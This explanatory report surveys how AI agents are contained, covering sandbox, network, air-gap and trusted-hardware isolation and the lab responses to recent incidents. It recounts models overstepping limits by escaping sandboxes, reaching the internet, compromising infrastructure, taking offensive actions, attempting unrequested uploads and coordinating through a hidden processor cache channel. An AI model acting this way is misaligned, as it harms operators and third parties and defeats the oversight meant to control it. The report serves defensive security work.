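
The third experiment is the least decisive, because a model with solvable tasks may never try to escape even a weak sandbox. The first two could show that both sides are right. If weak models stay inside a poor sandbox and strong models stay inside a good one, the failure required both a strong model and a poor sandbox.

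The companies have published partial evidence. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. The model's abilities had not changed, so ability alone cannot explain the incident. But the result doesn't show that a better network would have contained it, because the change affected the model's behavior.

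Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a result closer to the second experiment. Automated monitors reviewed recent internal tests run inside the company's sandbox software. They found models using configuration mistakes, but no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach external resources it was not supposed to access. This favours poor security as the explanation, at least for Anthropic's models and sandbox.

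Anthropic also tested whether Claude had simply believed the claim that it was in a simulation, using a transcript edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Correcting the false instruction would therefore not have been a reliable remedy.

On this evidence, poor security best explains how Claude reached the internet, but not what it did there. Poor security only partly explains OpenAI's case. Its operators missed warnings and left out monitoring, but its agents also found flaws that competent testing had missed. Fixing a configuration mistake may be enough for today's agents, but a network that will admit more capable ones next year needs some extra protection against flaws nobody has found yet.

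### The laboratories restrict internet access

By late August, OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it strengthened its sandboxes and network controls. It also began requiring monitors on written reasoning in all training and testing that involved tool use by models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its released models.

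Despite these measures, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The second incident helps explain why the company then chose a much blunter restriction.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved the training of its most advanced models to offline environments. These models now train with a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI made the change because of the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. The company evidently did not want to depend on any one of these.

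OpenAI also sped up its response to alarms. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A central system can then stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The Hugging Face intrusion involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. At that average rate, agents would take about 150 actions during the half-hour and three more before the system stopped them. Nearly all of the remaining delay comes from waiting for human judgement, so automatic shutdown, which OpenAI hopes to introduce for severe cases, would reduce it more than a faster central system would.

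Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also introduced a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

All of these restrictions apply to research and testing, so the companies' released products stay online.

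### What a closed test leaves out

The main objection to offline testing is that an agent may behave differently on the real web. On a live site, the last ticket may be sold while the agent is deciding, or an annoyed employee may answer a strange message. Stored pages and imitation shops do not reproduce these events, so an agent that performs well in offline tests may be unprepared for them.

Still, the live web is in some respects poorly suited to training and testing agents. Microsoft built *Echoverse*, a system of synthetic websites for agents that operate computers, partly because real sites keep changing. Their owners redesign pages, dates move on, and some sites slow down or block automated visitors. Training repeats a task thousands of times and needs the same conditions each time. If an agent succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday, a replica internet, or even a set of stored pages,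 lets its developer determine whether the agent or the website changed.

Whether the replica includes the place where a failure would occur matters more. An imitation police website could have recorded Claude's false tip as well as the real one, without bothering the police. The German wiki is a harder case, because a designer building a replica for web research would probably copy news sites and encyclopedias and might well leave out an obscure wiki that almost nobody used. A closed test is good at measuring known kinds of failure, but its designers must anticipate the opportunities for failure.

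A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which can distort the results in either direction. It may behave better because it expects someone to examine its work, or more recklessly because it thinks no real person can be hurt. For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and in 10% of situations it believes are real. If it recognises nine tests in ten, its developer will measure a rate of 1.9%, less than a fifth of the rate in actual use.

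Anthropic's edited transcript is useful evidence on the second possibility, because Mythos 5 did not stop when there were stronger signs that the situation was real. That experiment is too little to generalise from to other models and tasks, but developers could repeat the comparison across many tests, varying the real and simulated cues while keeping the systems closed. A large difference in behaviour would show them how far to distrust their offline results.

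Closed tests therefore make most sense for dangerous abilities and early versions of a model, where a mistake on a live system could do serious harm. Passing them is weaker evidence that an agent is ready for unsupervised work. A developer could follow them with a supervised trial on a few real services whose owners have agreed to take part. That would restore some realism without using uninformed strangers as test subjects, the way the wiki's moderators and the Philadelphia police were used.

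### From test environments to working networks

The published cases mostly concern models in training or testing, often with safeguards turned off and instructions to attack something. Deployed agents usually have safeguards on and no such instructions. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four cybersecurity incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction with ChatGPT's normal setup supports this. AISI's figure of 21% is therefore not a good estimate of how often a deployed agent, such as a booking agent, will interfere with somebody's computer.

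The cases also don't establish that deployed agents are safe. The test agents caused trouble while pursuing a score, and no report attributes the incidents to an outsider feeding them hostile instructions. A deployed agent is exposed to prompt injection, and it can do harm through its permitted connections without escaping. Anthropic's October report comes somewhat closer to these conditions because it covers internal use as well as tests, but the people involved were still Anthropic's own staff.

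None of the environments was a working agent-only network, where gateways control access to real services for agents from many organisations. An operator therefore can't use the incidents to estimate how often such gateways would fail or how much useful work they would block. But the incidents are a reason to test the network with thousands of agents at once, and to assume that some will keep trying after the first refusal.

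## How can agents be isolated from other networks?

Engineers isolate agents by limiting what they can access on their own machine, using containers and virtual machines, and by limiting where that machine can send data, using firewalls, one-way links and air gaps. People call both "sandboxing", but the two protect against different things. An agent in a secure virtual machine with an open internet connection can still email a patient's records to anyone, while one in a weak container with no connection would have to break out of the container before it could send them.

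### Containers

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and network connections for every other program. A container is a group of programs that the kernel allows to use only part of the machine, such as certain files. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, so they use few resources and start quickly. The kernel normally stops an agent in a container from reading another customer's files, but a flaw in the kernel may let the agent out. The agent can also use any folder or credential that the operator has left accessible to it.

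A container's network access is a separate setting, and operators can mistakenly leave it open. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM researchers tested the security of two commercial agent products in 2025 by attacking them. One product diagnosed and repaired bugs reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. The other let users build and publish chatbot agents. Both ran the agents' code in containers with excessive privileges, unrestricted access to files and open outbound connections.

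The researchers took control of the containers in both products. Through the GitHub assistant, they reached storage holding copies of other repositories. In the chatbot product, they found security certificates, internal service addresses and files left over from earlier sessions. One customer could have read files left by another.

The GitHub assistant's developers had relied on its cloud infrastructure because it had safely hosted ordinary applications. But those applications have a fixed set of functions, whereas an agent writes and runs new code in response to what it reads. Monitoring did not flag the attack either, because the activity came from a trusted internal service instead of an unfamiliar outside address. The researchers reported the flaws so the developers could fix them. Two products are a small sample, but both had gone through stricter review than most open-source agents,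 so inexperienced developers are probably not the only ones making these mistakes.

Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in four popular open-source agents. All four enforced their file-access rules at the same privilege level they used to process incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text processing may be able to get around the rules. Pirch and colleagues conclude that ordinary operating-system isolation, which puts enforcement out of the agent's reach, would fix many of the flaws they found.

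A sound container may still share files with programs outside it. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) discusses research by Pillar Security in which a coding agent never left its sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside later ran. In terms of the path condition, the file was a connection that the sandbox's designers had not accounted for.

### MicroVMs

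A virtual machine (VM) is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor creates the VMs on a physical machine and keeps them apart. A microVM is a stripped-down VM that starts quickly and imitates few devices. Agents in separate microVMs share the processor, the memory chips and the hypervisor, but not a kernel. An agent that exploits a flaw in its kernel gains control of only its own microVM, and needs to exploit another flaw to escape it.

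That extra barrier may not be enough for the most capable models. Trail of Bits tested whether an ordinary VM could contain GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in computer security. According to a passage quoted in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026), the model escaped often enough to convince the tester that the VM could not hold it. The tester blamed the amount of software that an off-the-shelf VM exposes to the agent, which even a harmless feature such as a display increases. MicroVMs leave out most of these features, so they might have worked better.

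Agents in separate virtual machines can still share hardware. *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware) reports that agents in separate microVMs, with no network or shared files, communicated through a shared processor. Operators who need to prevent agents from coordinating may therefore need to run them on different physical machines, which costs more.

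MicroVMs can also prevent one customer's files from being left behind for the next customer to find. Amazon Web Services' sample design, *Compute*, creates a microVM for each coding task and destroys it when the task ends. An agent working on a week-long project therefore needs to store its work elsewhere.

### Google's Agent Compute Engine

In October 2026, Google announced Agent Compute Engine, a service that gives every agent session its own microVM. *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* (Venkatapathy and Jnagal, 2026) explains that Google built it because existing cloud services were not designed for hundreds of millions of agents. Google already runs its Gemini work agent on the service. It plans to offer customers a preview in the coming months but has given no firm date or price, according to *Google Cloud Plans Preview of Isolated Agent Compute Engine* (EconoTimes, 2026).

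The design splits each agent in two. Google calls the program that consults the model the "brain" and keeps it outside the sandbox. The "hands", which run code, commands and web browsers, stay inside. Le Fil IA's *Google Cloud lance Agent Compute Engine* (2026), an automated French news summary, describes the path of a request from the hands to an outside service:

1. The microVM has no ordinary network interface, so the request can leave only through a narrow channel to a proxy on the same physical machine.
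2. The proxy passes the request to a gateway elsewhere.
3. The gateway identifies the sandbox from a certificate that is valid only for that session, and checks the request against the customer's policies.
4. If the policies allow the request, the gateway adds the real password or key for the outside service and sends it on.

Google's designers assumed that an attacker might control everything inside the sandbox, so they kept the real credentials outside it, as Maiti did on a smaller scale at the healthcare company. The physical machines do not permanently store agents' files, and security chips check the machines' firmware, according to ServerNews' *Google Cloud представила Agent Compute Engine* (2026).

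In principle, this network passes the deletion test, because an agent without the proxy and gateway has no route to anything. The test also has to include storage, because a program elsewhere might read files from an agent's persistent workspace. An attacker who uses prompt injection can't steal the key to a hospital's records, but a deceived agent can still send requests to which the gateway will add that key, and it can leak whatever it has already read. Le Fil IA's comment that prompt injection now has nothing left to steal is therefore overstated.

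#### Speed and density

Agents spend most of their time waiting for a model or a person. Google's service saves the state of an idle microVM, frees its resources and restores it when the agent next needs to act. If ten agents each worked for one minute in every ten, and never at the same time, they could share the resources that one would otherwise occupy. MicroVMs on the same machine also share a single copy of the operating system in memory, and each uses extra memory only for what it changes.

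The published performance figures are mostly for Agent Substrate, a related open-source project that Google Cloud says moves agents on and off ready machines in real time. In a test with 200,000 agents, it reportedly reached 500 activations a second, and suspending and resuming took less than 500 milliseconds. *Google anuncia Agent Compute Engine* (Rockweew, 2026) credits this test to the commercial service, but Le Fil IA attributes it to Agent Substrate and notes that Google gave no start-up or density figures for the service. *Google научила миллионы ИИ-агентов «засыпать» и просыпаться за 0,5 секунды* (Antipov, 2026) also reports the half-second figure for Agent Substrate 1.0.

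Waking an agent takes at most half a second, which is short compared with the time a model often takes to answer. If an agent slept after each of a task's 100 tool calls, waking it would add at most 50 seconds. If every agent were needed at once, waking all 200,000 at 500 a second would take almost seven minutes.

Rockweew also reports Google's claim that the service fits ten times as many agents on a server. ServerNews quotes Google making this comparison with traditional virtual machines, but without a number. *Google Cloud boosts AI agent density with GKE sandbox* (Mitchell, 2026) reports another Google test, in which better scheduling more than tripled the number of agents on one machine. The test used a set-up designed to save money and started from Google Cloud's baseline of one microVM per agent.

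All of these figures come from Google, which sells the services. They mostly compare one way of running isolated agents with another, so a buyer can't use them to work out how much slower or more expensive a microVM is than a plain container. An agent that compiles programs all day will also benefit much less from sleeping than one that waits for emails. A hospital should run its own agent both ways and compare the bills before relying on Google's figures.

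### Network segments

A network segment is a group of machines whose traffic can reach other groups only through routers or firewalls that the operator controls. Segments may share cables, switches, administrators and services such as software updates. The firewall's rules enforce the boundary, and the safest default is to refuse every connection nobody has approved.

Segments limit both what an agent can reach outside and how far an intruder can spread. If a company puts 1,000 agents in one open segment, an attacker who takes over one of them can connect directly to the other 999. If the company splits them into 20 separate segments of 50, the attacker can connect directly to only 49.

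InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* describes a case that shows the value of refusing connections by default. In October 2026, the AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried, without being asked, to upload a short piece of test text to an outside storage service. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no route out. Cohere could not establish whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, but the sandbox would have blocked the upload in either case. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, but an operator whose agents made a million calls a day could still see several attempts daily.

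The boundary works only if it is configured correctly. Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Service Controls and Private Service Connect with sandboxes* includes a configuration in which a single true-or-false value controls whether a sandbox has outbound access. The example also routes the traffic into the customer's private network, where the customer can apply its own rules. Without such rules, setting that value incorrectly would give the sandbox outbound access.

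Even with correct settings, the hospital agent can reach approved destinations, so it could send the laboratory more information than it should unless another device inspects what it sends.

### One-way links

A data diode, or one-way link, carries data in one direction only. It is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no attack on the software at either end can reverse the flow of data.

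The protection a one-way link provides depends on its direction. If it points into the agent's network, documents can enter but secrets can't leave through it. A hostile document could still trick the agent into damaging records, though the agent could not send them to the attacker. If the link points outwards, no instructions can enter through it, but the agent can send out anything it has access to. Installing one link in each direction recreates an ordinary two-way connection, unless something checks the contents.

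One-way links are awkward to use because most internet services depend on replies. The sender can't learn whether a file has arrived, so it may have to send it several times. An agent behind a link that only carries data inward can't request a web page, so somebody outside has to guess what the agent will need and send it in advance.

### Guarded transfer points

A guarded transfer point is a machine, usually called a guard, that connects two networks of different sensitivity and passes only messages that meet strict rules. Militaries use guards between networks with different levels of secrecy. Both networks share the guard, and its software enforces the boundary, sometimes with a human reviewer.

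A guard is a particularly strict gateway. It may accept only a few message formats and copy the approved fields into a new message instead of forwarding the original. For a blood test, those fields could be a patient number, a date of birth and a code from a fixed list, so the new message would have no field for the patient's medical history. A false order in the correct format could still get through, because the guard checks only the order's form, not whether the patient needs the test.

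A guard lets the two networks exchange data in both directions, which a one-way link can't do. It is weaker in one respect, because a flaw in its software might let an attacker through. No software flaw can send data backwards through a one-way link, because the detector at its receiving end can't emit light.

### Air gaps

An air gap removes even the guarded connection. Michael Bell, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs on the Hugging Face intrusion, points out that OpenAI's sandbox contained third-party software with a path to the outside world, and that real air gaps have no such path.

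People still have to carry software updates and documents into a physically isolated network, and usually some results out. A drive can bring in a malicious document as well as a cable can, and an employee can carry secrets out by accident or because the agent has persuaded them to. Isolation mainly slows an attacker down. An attacker who needs an employee to carry a drive across a room can't complete thousands of steps in a weekend, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

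An air-gapped agent's model must also run inside the isolated network. Many agents use models that run on a supplier's machines, so they send everything they read to the supplier. To avoid this, the hospital would have to buy and operate its own hardware and choose a model whose owner lets customers run it themselves. Otherwise, it would have to connect to the supplier and rely on trusted hardware to protect the data there.

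According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard University, James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali have proposed a system called Guillotine that combines an air gap with a specially designed hypervisor. They treat advanced AI as a potential rogue actor. Hardware would enforce the isolation, with fail-safes similar to those of a nuclear power plant. Such a system makes sense for studying a dangerous model, but a booking agent could do almost nothing in it.

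### Which of the hospital agent's tasks survive?

Each separation leaves the hospital agent with a different set of abilities:

| Separation | Patient records | Blood tests | Drug guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container or microVM alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network segment with gateways | Yes | Yes, from the approved laboratory | Approved websites only |
| One-way link into the agent's network | Yes, if the records are inside | Drafts only | Copies that staff select and send in |
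| Guarded transfer point | Yes | Yes, in a fixed format | Copies that pass the guard's checks |
| Air gap | Only records kept or copied inside | Drafts only | Copies that staff carry in |

Patient records are the easiest to keep available to the agent because the hospital can place them on the agent's side of any boundary. An air gap is still inconvenient, since doctors use the same records all day from connected computers and the agent would have to work from copies. Drug guidance is available in some form under every kind of isolation. If the agent searches a stored copy, its search terms can't reveal a patient's condition to outsiders. However, the copy may be out of date or lack the rare combination of medicines that the agent needs to check.

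Ordering tests is the hardest task to isolate because it has to affect someone outside. But the hospital can use different kinds of separation for different tasks. It could keep the agent and the records in one segment, bring in drug guidance over a one-way link and send orders through a guard. If the model also ran inside the segment, the guard would be the only electronic way out. A hostile web page could then cause an unnecessary blood test, but using it to extract a patient's history would be very difficult. That protection seems worth the loss of unrestricted web search, provided that staff keep the stored guidance current.

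### How isolation fails

Isolation can fail because the barrier has a flaw, because its operator configured it wrongly, or because an agent does harm through a connection the operator meant to allow. These failures need different remedies.

GPT-5.6-Cyber got out of an ordinary VM through a flaw in the barrier itself. Operators can repair known flaws and remove features that the agent doesn't need, but they can't repair a flaw that nobody has found. They therefore also need a second barrier that doesn't share the first one's software.

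Configuration mistakes are a more ordinary problem, and they sometimes go unnoticed. Mark Bartlett, who writes InsiderLLM, tested several ways of cutting an agent off from the network and found two that failed without warning. One setting that was supposed to block the network let everything through, and a firewall rule meant for the agent interfered with other users' connections. Bartlett found these failures by trying to connect from inside, a test that takes a few minutes and that every operator should repeat after each change. More elaborate controls create more chances for error. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, has allowlists at several levels and complicated rules for which takes priority, and Eykholt and colleagues warn that users may weaken their protection without noticing.

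A permitted connection can allow harm even if the barrier is perfect and the settings are as intended. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of a gym's agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. A stronger microVM would not stop the agent from changing another member's reservation, so the operator would have to limit the permission to one member's bookings.

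One incident can involve several of these failures. GitLab (2026) emphasises that the agents at OpenAI escaped through the one service on their sandbox's allowlist. OpenAI had meant to permit that service, but flaws in it gave the agents general internet access. Even an allowlist with one entry can be much less safe than an air gap, because its safety depends on every piece of software behind that entry. For the separate wiki incident, Alderson's *ai safety vs security* puts more blame on configuration, because the rules meant to stop agents from writing to the web left obvious ways to do so.

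As agents become more useful, the connections they are allowed matter more. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) explains that the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but wider access makes each one potentially more damaging. If failures became half as common but did ten times as much damage on average, the expected damage would still rise fivefold.

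### Can sandboxing contain capable agents?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) mainly weighs other people's arguments on this question. The events Green recounts support both sides. OpenAI's agents got out through their only permitted exit, which suggests that even a narrow opening is dangerous. But OpenAI's staff also missed the early warnings and, when they rebuilt the crashed service in July, failed to fix an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. Green notes similar incidents at Anthropic and Google, and thinks the known cases may be a small part of the total.

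An operator who relies on sandboxing alone has to believe that the barrier works, that staff will maintain it, and that the agent can do no serious harm through its permitted connections.

The evidence on whether sandboxes hold is mixed. Cohere's sandbox held, but the model inside made an ordinary upload request and did not attack the barrier. Anthropic's sandbox software also held in the tests that its monitors reviewed, although monitors can miss things. In Trail of Bits' test, a model that was trying to escape succeeded, but it was in an ordinary VM, which is an easier target than a minimal microVM with no network interface. A better test would run the same model in such a microVM thousands of times.

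Staff are the weaker point, even at organisations with skilled engineers, such as those involved in the IBM tests, Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations and OpenAI's unrepaired flaw. Eykholt and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers need ready-made, hardened sandboxes they can use without becoming security experts. Google's service is a step in that direction because customers can't forget to close a network interface they never gave the agent, though they still have to write the gateway's policies correctly.

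The risk from permitted connections depends on the agent's job. An agent that orders blood tests, moves money or changes software can do harm using only those connections, so its operator also needs limits on each action.

Schneier is much more pessimistic in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, arguing that attempts at control are futile and that policy should turn to defence. Defence is necessary because a company can't choose how carefully other people sandbox their agents. But a company can also confine its own agents, and much of the work is the same as hardening its systems. For instance, restricting outbound connections makes it harder for an agent to escape and for an intruder to send data out.

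## What can trusted hardware prove about an enclave?

A sandbox protects other systems from an agent, but it doesn't protect the agent's data from whoever runs the machine. If the hospital uses a model hosted by a cloud company, every record the agent reads passes through the memory of that company's computers, where an administrator could copy it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature meant to prevent this by shielding a running program and its data from the machine's owner and other software. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running. The hospital can use a sound attestation to check which program will receive its records, but not whether that program will handle them well.

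### What a TEE protects

Encryption commonly protects data in storage and in transit, but a program normally has to decrypt data to work on it. A TEE keeps the data encrypted in the machine's main memory and decrypts it only inside the processor. The operating system and the hypervisor, which can ordinarily read everything on a machine, can read this data only in encrypted form. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) consider TEEs the only practical way to protect a running language model, because homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without ever decrypting it, can be up to 10,000 times slower.

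Different TEEs protect different amounts of software. Intel's SGX can protect a single program. When that program needs something from outside, such as a file, it has to leave the protected area, and SGX doesn't protect the software that handles the request. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software runs without changes. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to work with than SGX. But the data's owner has to trust the virtual machine's entire operating system, since a flaw anywhere in it could expose the records.

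Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's confidential computing feature extends the protection to them. The main processor's TEE and the GPU exchange only encrypted data. Published accounts disagree about whether data also stays encrypted in the GPU's own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says it does. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says that access controls protect the memory without encrypting it, which would explain why calculations inside the GPU hardly slow down. Either arrangement keeps other software out, but the difference could matter if somebody attacked the hardware itself.

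According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), a TEE separates who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. In the hospital's case, the cloud company would run the chip, a chipmaker such as Intel would secure it, and the hospital would control the data. The hospital no longer has to trust every administrator at the cloud company, but it does have to trust the chipmaker's design and signing keys, and the people who wrote the program inside the TEE. The cloud company can still switch the machine off.

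### Attestation step by step

Before it sends any records, the hospital needs evidence that the remote machine has a genuine TEE and is running the agreed software. Suppose its engineers have reviewed the agent program and calculated its hash, a short code computed from the whole program that changes if anybody alters a single character. Call this approved value *m₀*. The exchange then has five steps:

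1. **Measurement.** As the TEE loads the software, the hardware calculates its hash, *m*.
2. **Challenge.** The hospital sends the machine a new random number, *n*.
3. **Signature.** The processor puts *m* and *n* in a report and signs it with a key that nobody outside the chip should have. A certificate from the chipmaker vouches for the key.
4. **Comparison.** A verifier, in this case a server at the hospital, checks the signature and the certificate and compares the report with the expected values.
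5. **Release.** If everything matches, the hospital sends the TEE the key that decrypts the records.

The rule for the last step is:

*Release the key only if the signature is valid,* m = m₀ *and the report contains* n.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. If the model runs on an Nvidia GPU, the hospital needs a second report from the GPU. Asad and Grunseid explain that the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the whole chain of checks succeeds.

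The comparison depends on somebody keeping *m₀* current. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the freshness of the reference values, the TEE and the chipmaker's attestation service among the factors that determine how strong the evidence is. Every software update changes *m*, so somebody has to review the update and approve a new *m₀*. A hospital that falls behind will either lock out its own agent or keep accepting a version with known flaws.

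#### What the measurement can miss

An attestation covers only what the hardware measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit of the TEEs behind WhatsApp's AI features. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In two cases, the system loaded configuration data that the measurement didn't cover, so someone who controlled the server could have exposed users' messages while the attestation still appeared valid. The attestation reports also lacked a random number from the user's device, so an attacker who had broken into a TEE once could have kept presenting its old report.

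Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, partly fixed four and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits blames the implementation rather than the idea of a TEE, and expects other systems to contain similar mistakes. If a company with Meta's resources made them, smaller suppliers probably will too. A hospital should therefore ask to see an independent audit as well as a valid attestation.

Other gaps lie outside the customer's software. On Nvidia's B300 servers, several GPUs can form a protected group connected by a fast internal network. Yin and Wang note that the customer can't yet attest the program that manages this network or the routes it sets up.

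### Systems already in use

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The device encrypts each request only for a small group of servers whose attested software appears in a public log. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days so that outside researchers can inspect it. An iPhone's owner can't review server software, but a researcher who found a problem could warn everyone. The servers delete a user's data after answering. Apple also left out remote access and general-purpose logging, which administrators normally use to find faults.

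The arrangement still requires a lot of trust in Apple, which both runs and secures the chips. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) warned that attestation offers users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Researchers could use the log to catch Apple publishing harmful software, but it wouldn't help if Apple used its keys to certify a false report.

*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes a private, text-only AI chat that Meta has built on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, so the chipmakers are separate from the company that runs the servers. It also describes a planned feature that would give people private help within an existing WhatsApp conversation. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether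 TEEs on a company's servers solve the privacy problem. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's device. The hospital's equivalent would be to run the model on its own machines.

### Agents inside TEEs

An agent is harder to host than a private chat because it works for longer, calls outside tools and may share a machine with other agents. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine. Giving each agent its own virtual machine would be slow and expensive, since each one took about 18 seconds to start and AMD's hardware allows only about 500 per server. The processor's privilege levels isolate agents from the software that controls them, and sandboxes isolate the agents from each other. The controlling software checks each tool call against the user's rules and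 records it in a log that reveals tampering.

Omega attests the platform, the model and the agent separately, which took 8.3, 15.6 and 1.6 seconds in tests. If the platform and model haven't changed, Omega can reuse earlier results, so starting another agent might add little more than the 1.6 seconds needed to attest it. However, the prototype ran without the hardware privilege levels, whose overhead Bodea and colleagues estimated separately. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of Omega's speed than of its ability to contain a hostile agent.

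Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use a TEE to check a developer's claims. A developer who offers an agent online may claim to use a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's answers, without actually running it. Jin and colleagues put an OpenClaw agent and a guardrail in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. For each question *x* and answer *r*, the signed report contains the measurement of the guardrail program and a second hash:

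*d = Hash(x, r)*

A user who has the question and the answer can calculate *d* and confirm that the answer passed through the named guardrail. The developer doesn't have to reveal the agent's own instructions. In 210 trials, Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail, the report or the answer, and the user's check detected every alteration.

An outside supplier ran the language model, so the TEE did not hide the conversation from that supplier. A hospital that copied the design could prove which guardrail it used but would still send patients' details to a third party that could read them.

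### The cost in speed

Researchers have measured how much TEEs reduce performance on several kinds of hardware. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and throughput is the amount of text a system processes in a given time.

| Study | Hardware | Model and task | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel Xeon Gold 6530 processor | Llama2, 1,024 tokens in and 128 out | 4.8–6.2% with SGX; 5.5–10.7% with TDX |
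| Chrapek and colleagues | Two linked Intel Xeon processors | Llama2 | 12.1–23.8% with TDX; up to 230% with SGX |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Nvidia H100 GPU | Llama2 7B, various input and batch sizes | 4.4–7.5% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight Nvidia B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly generating text | About 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, after tuning |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight Nvidia B200 GPUs | Training in-house models | 10–13% |
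| Yin and Wang | Nvidia B300 GPUs | Several models served with the vLLM software | 13–27% lower throughput |
| Bodea and colleagues | AMD EPYC 9654 processors and an Nvidia H100 | Agents using Llama 3.1 8B for tasks on websites | 7% more time per step than ordinary virtual machines; 36% more than containers |
| Jin and colleagues | Amazon's Nitro Enclaves | OpenClaw with GPT-5.1, the model outside the TEE | 25–38% longer to answer or run the guardrail |

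Most of the slowdown comes from moving data. On the B300, Yin and Wang found that the calculations that make up most of a model's work ran at 99.8% of their normal speed, but transfers between the main processor and the GPU fell to about a fifth of theirs. Chrapek and colleagues saw a similar effect when they spread a model over two processors. The hardware had to encrypt the traffic between the processors, and the TEE software also placed data inefficiently in memory.

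This helps to explain why two studies of the same GPU generation report such different performance losses. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 30–40% with unmodified software and 1–3% after configuring it properly. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of their loss for one type of model by changing one setting, and up to 92% under heavy load with a software patch. A loss of 20% would shrink to 8.6% with the setting or as little as 1.6% with the patch. Yin and Wang also rewrote the program that loads a model onto the GPU, which cut the loading time for GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4.

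The results warrant some caution because employees of companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing wrote both studies, and many of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. Intel also supported the work by Chrapek and colleagues. Still, the delay occurs in the same place in both studies. A hospital with an expert supplier will probably lose a few percent of the model's speed, while one that installs standard software could lose a third.

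Using a TEE can also raise the rental cost. Jin and colleagues paid 19.2 cents an hour for a machine large enough for the TEE, over 18 times the price of the small ordinary machine they used for comparison. The difference is about $130 a month, which a hospital could easily afford for one agent, but it would matter more to a company running thousands of small ones.

### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that defeated TEEs with cheap equipment. Battering RAM, from British universities and KU Leuven in Belgium, extracted sensitive information from protected Intel and AMD servers using a device that cost less than 50 euros. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, compromised Intel's SGX. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment for these two attacks at $50 to $1,000. Both worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of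 memory.

The third attack, TEE.fail, also worked on the newer DDR5 memory, so it affected the latest TEEs. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that an attacker could use such keys to run AI workloads on Nvidia GPUs without any TEE protection. Nvidia's attestation check would still succeed. This is worse than losing the data on one machine, because the hospital could follow every step correctly and still send its records to an unprotected computer.

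All three attacks require physical access to a server, and TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, according to Schneier's post. A remote attacker would normally lack both, but a cloud company's technicians might have them. KU Leuven's researchers also mention government surveillance and warn that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

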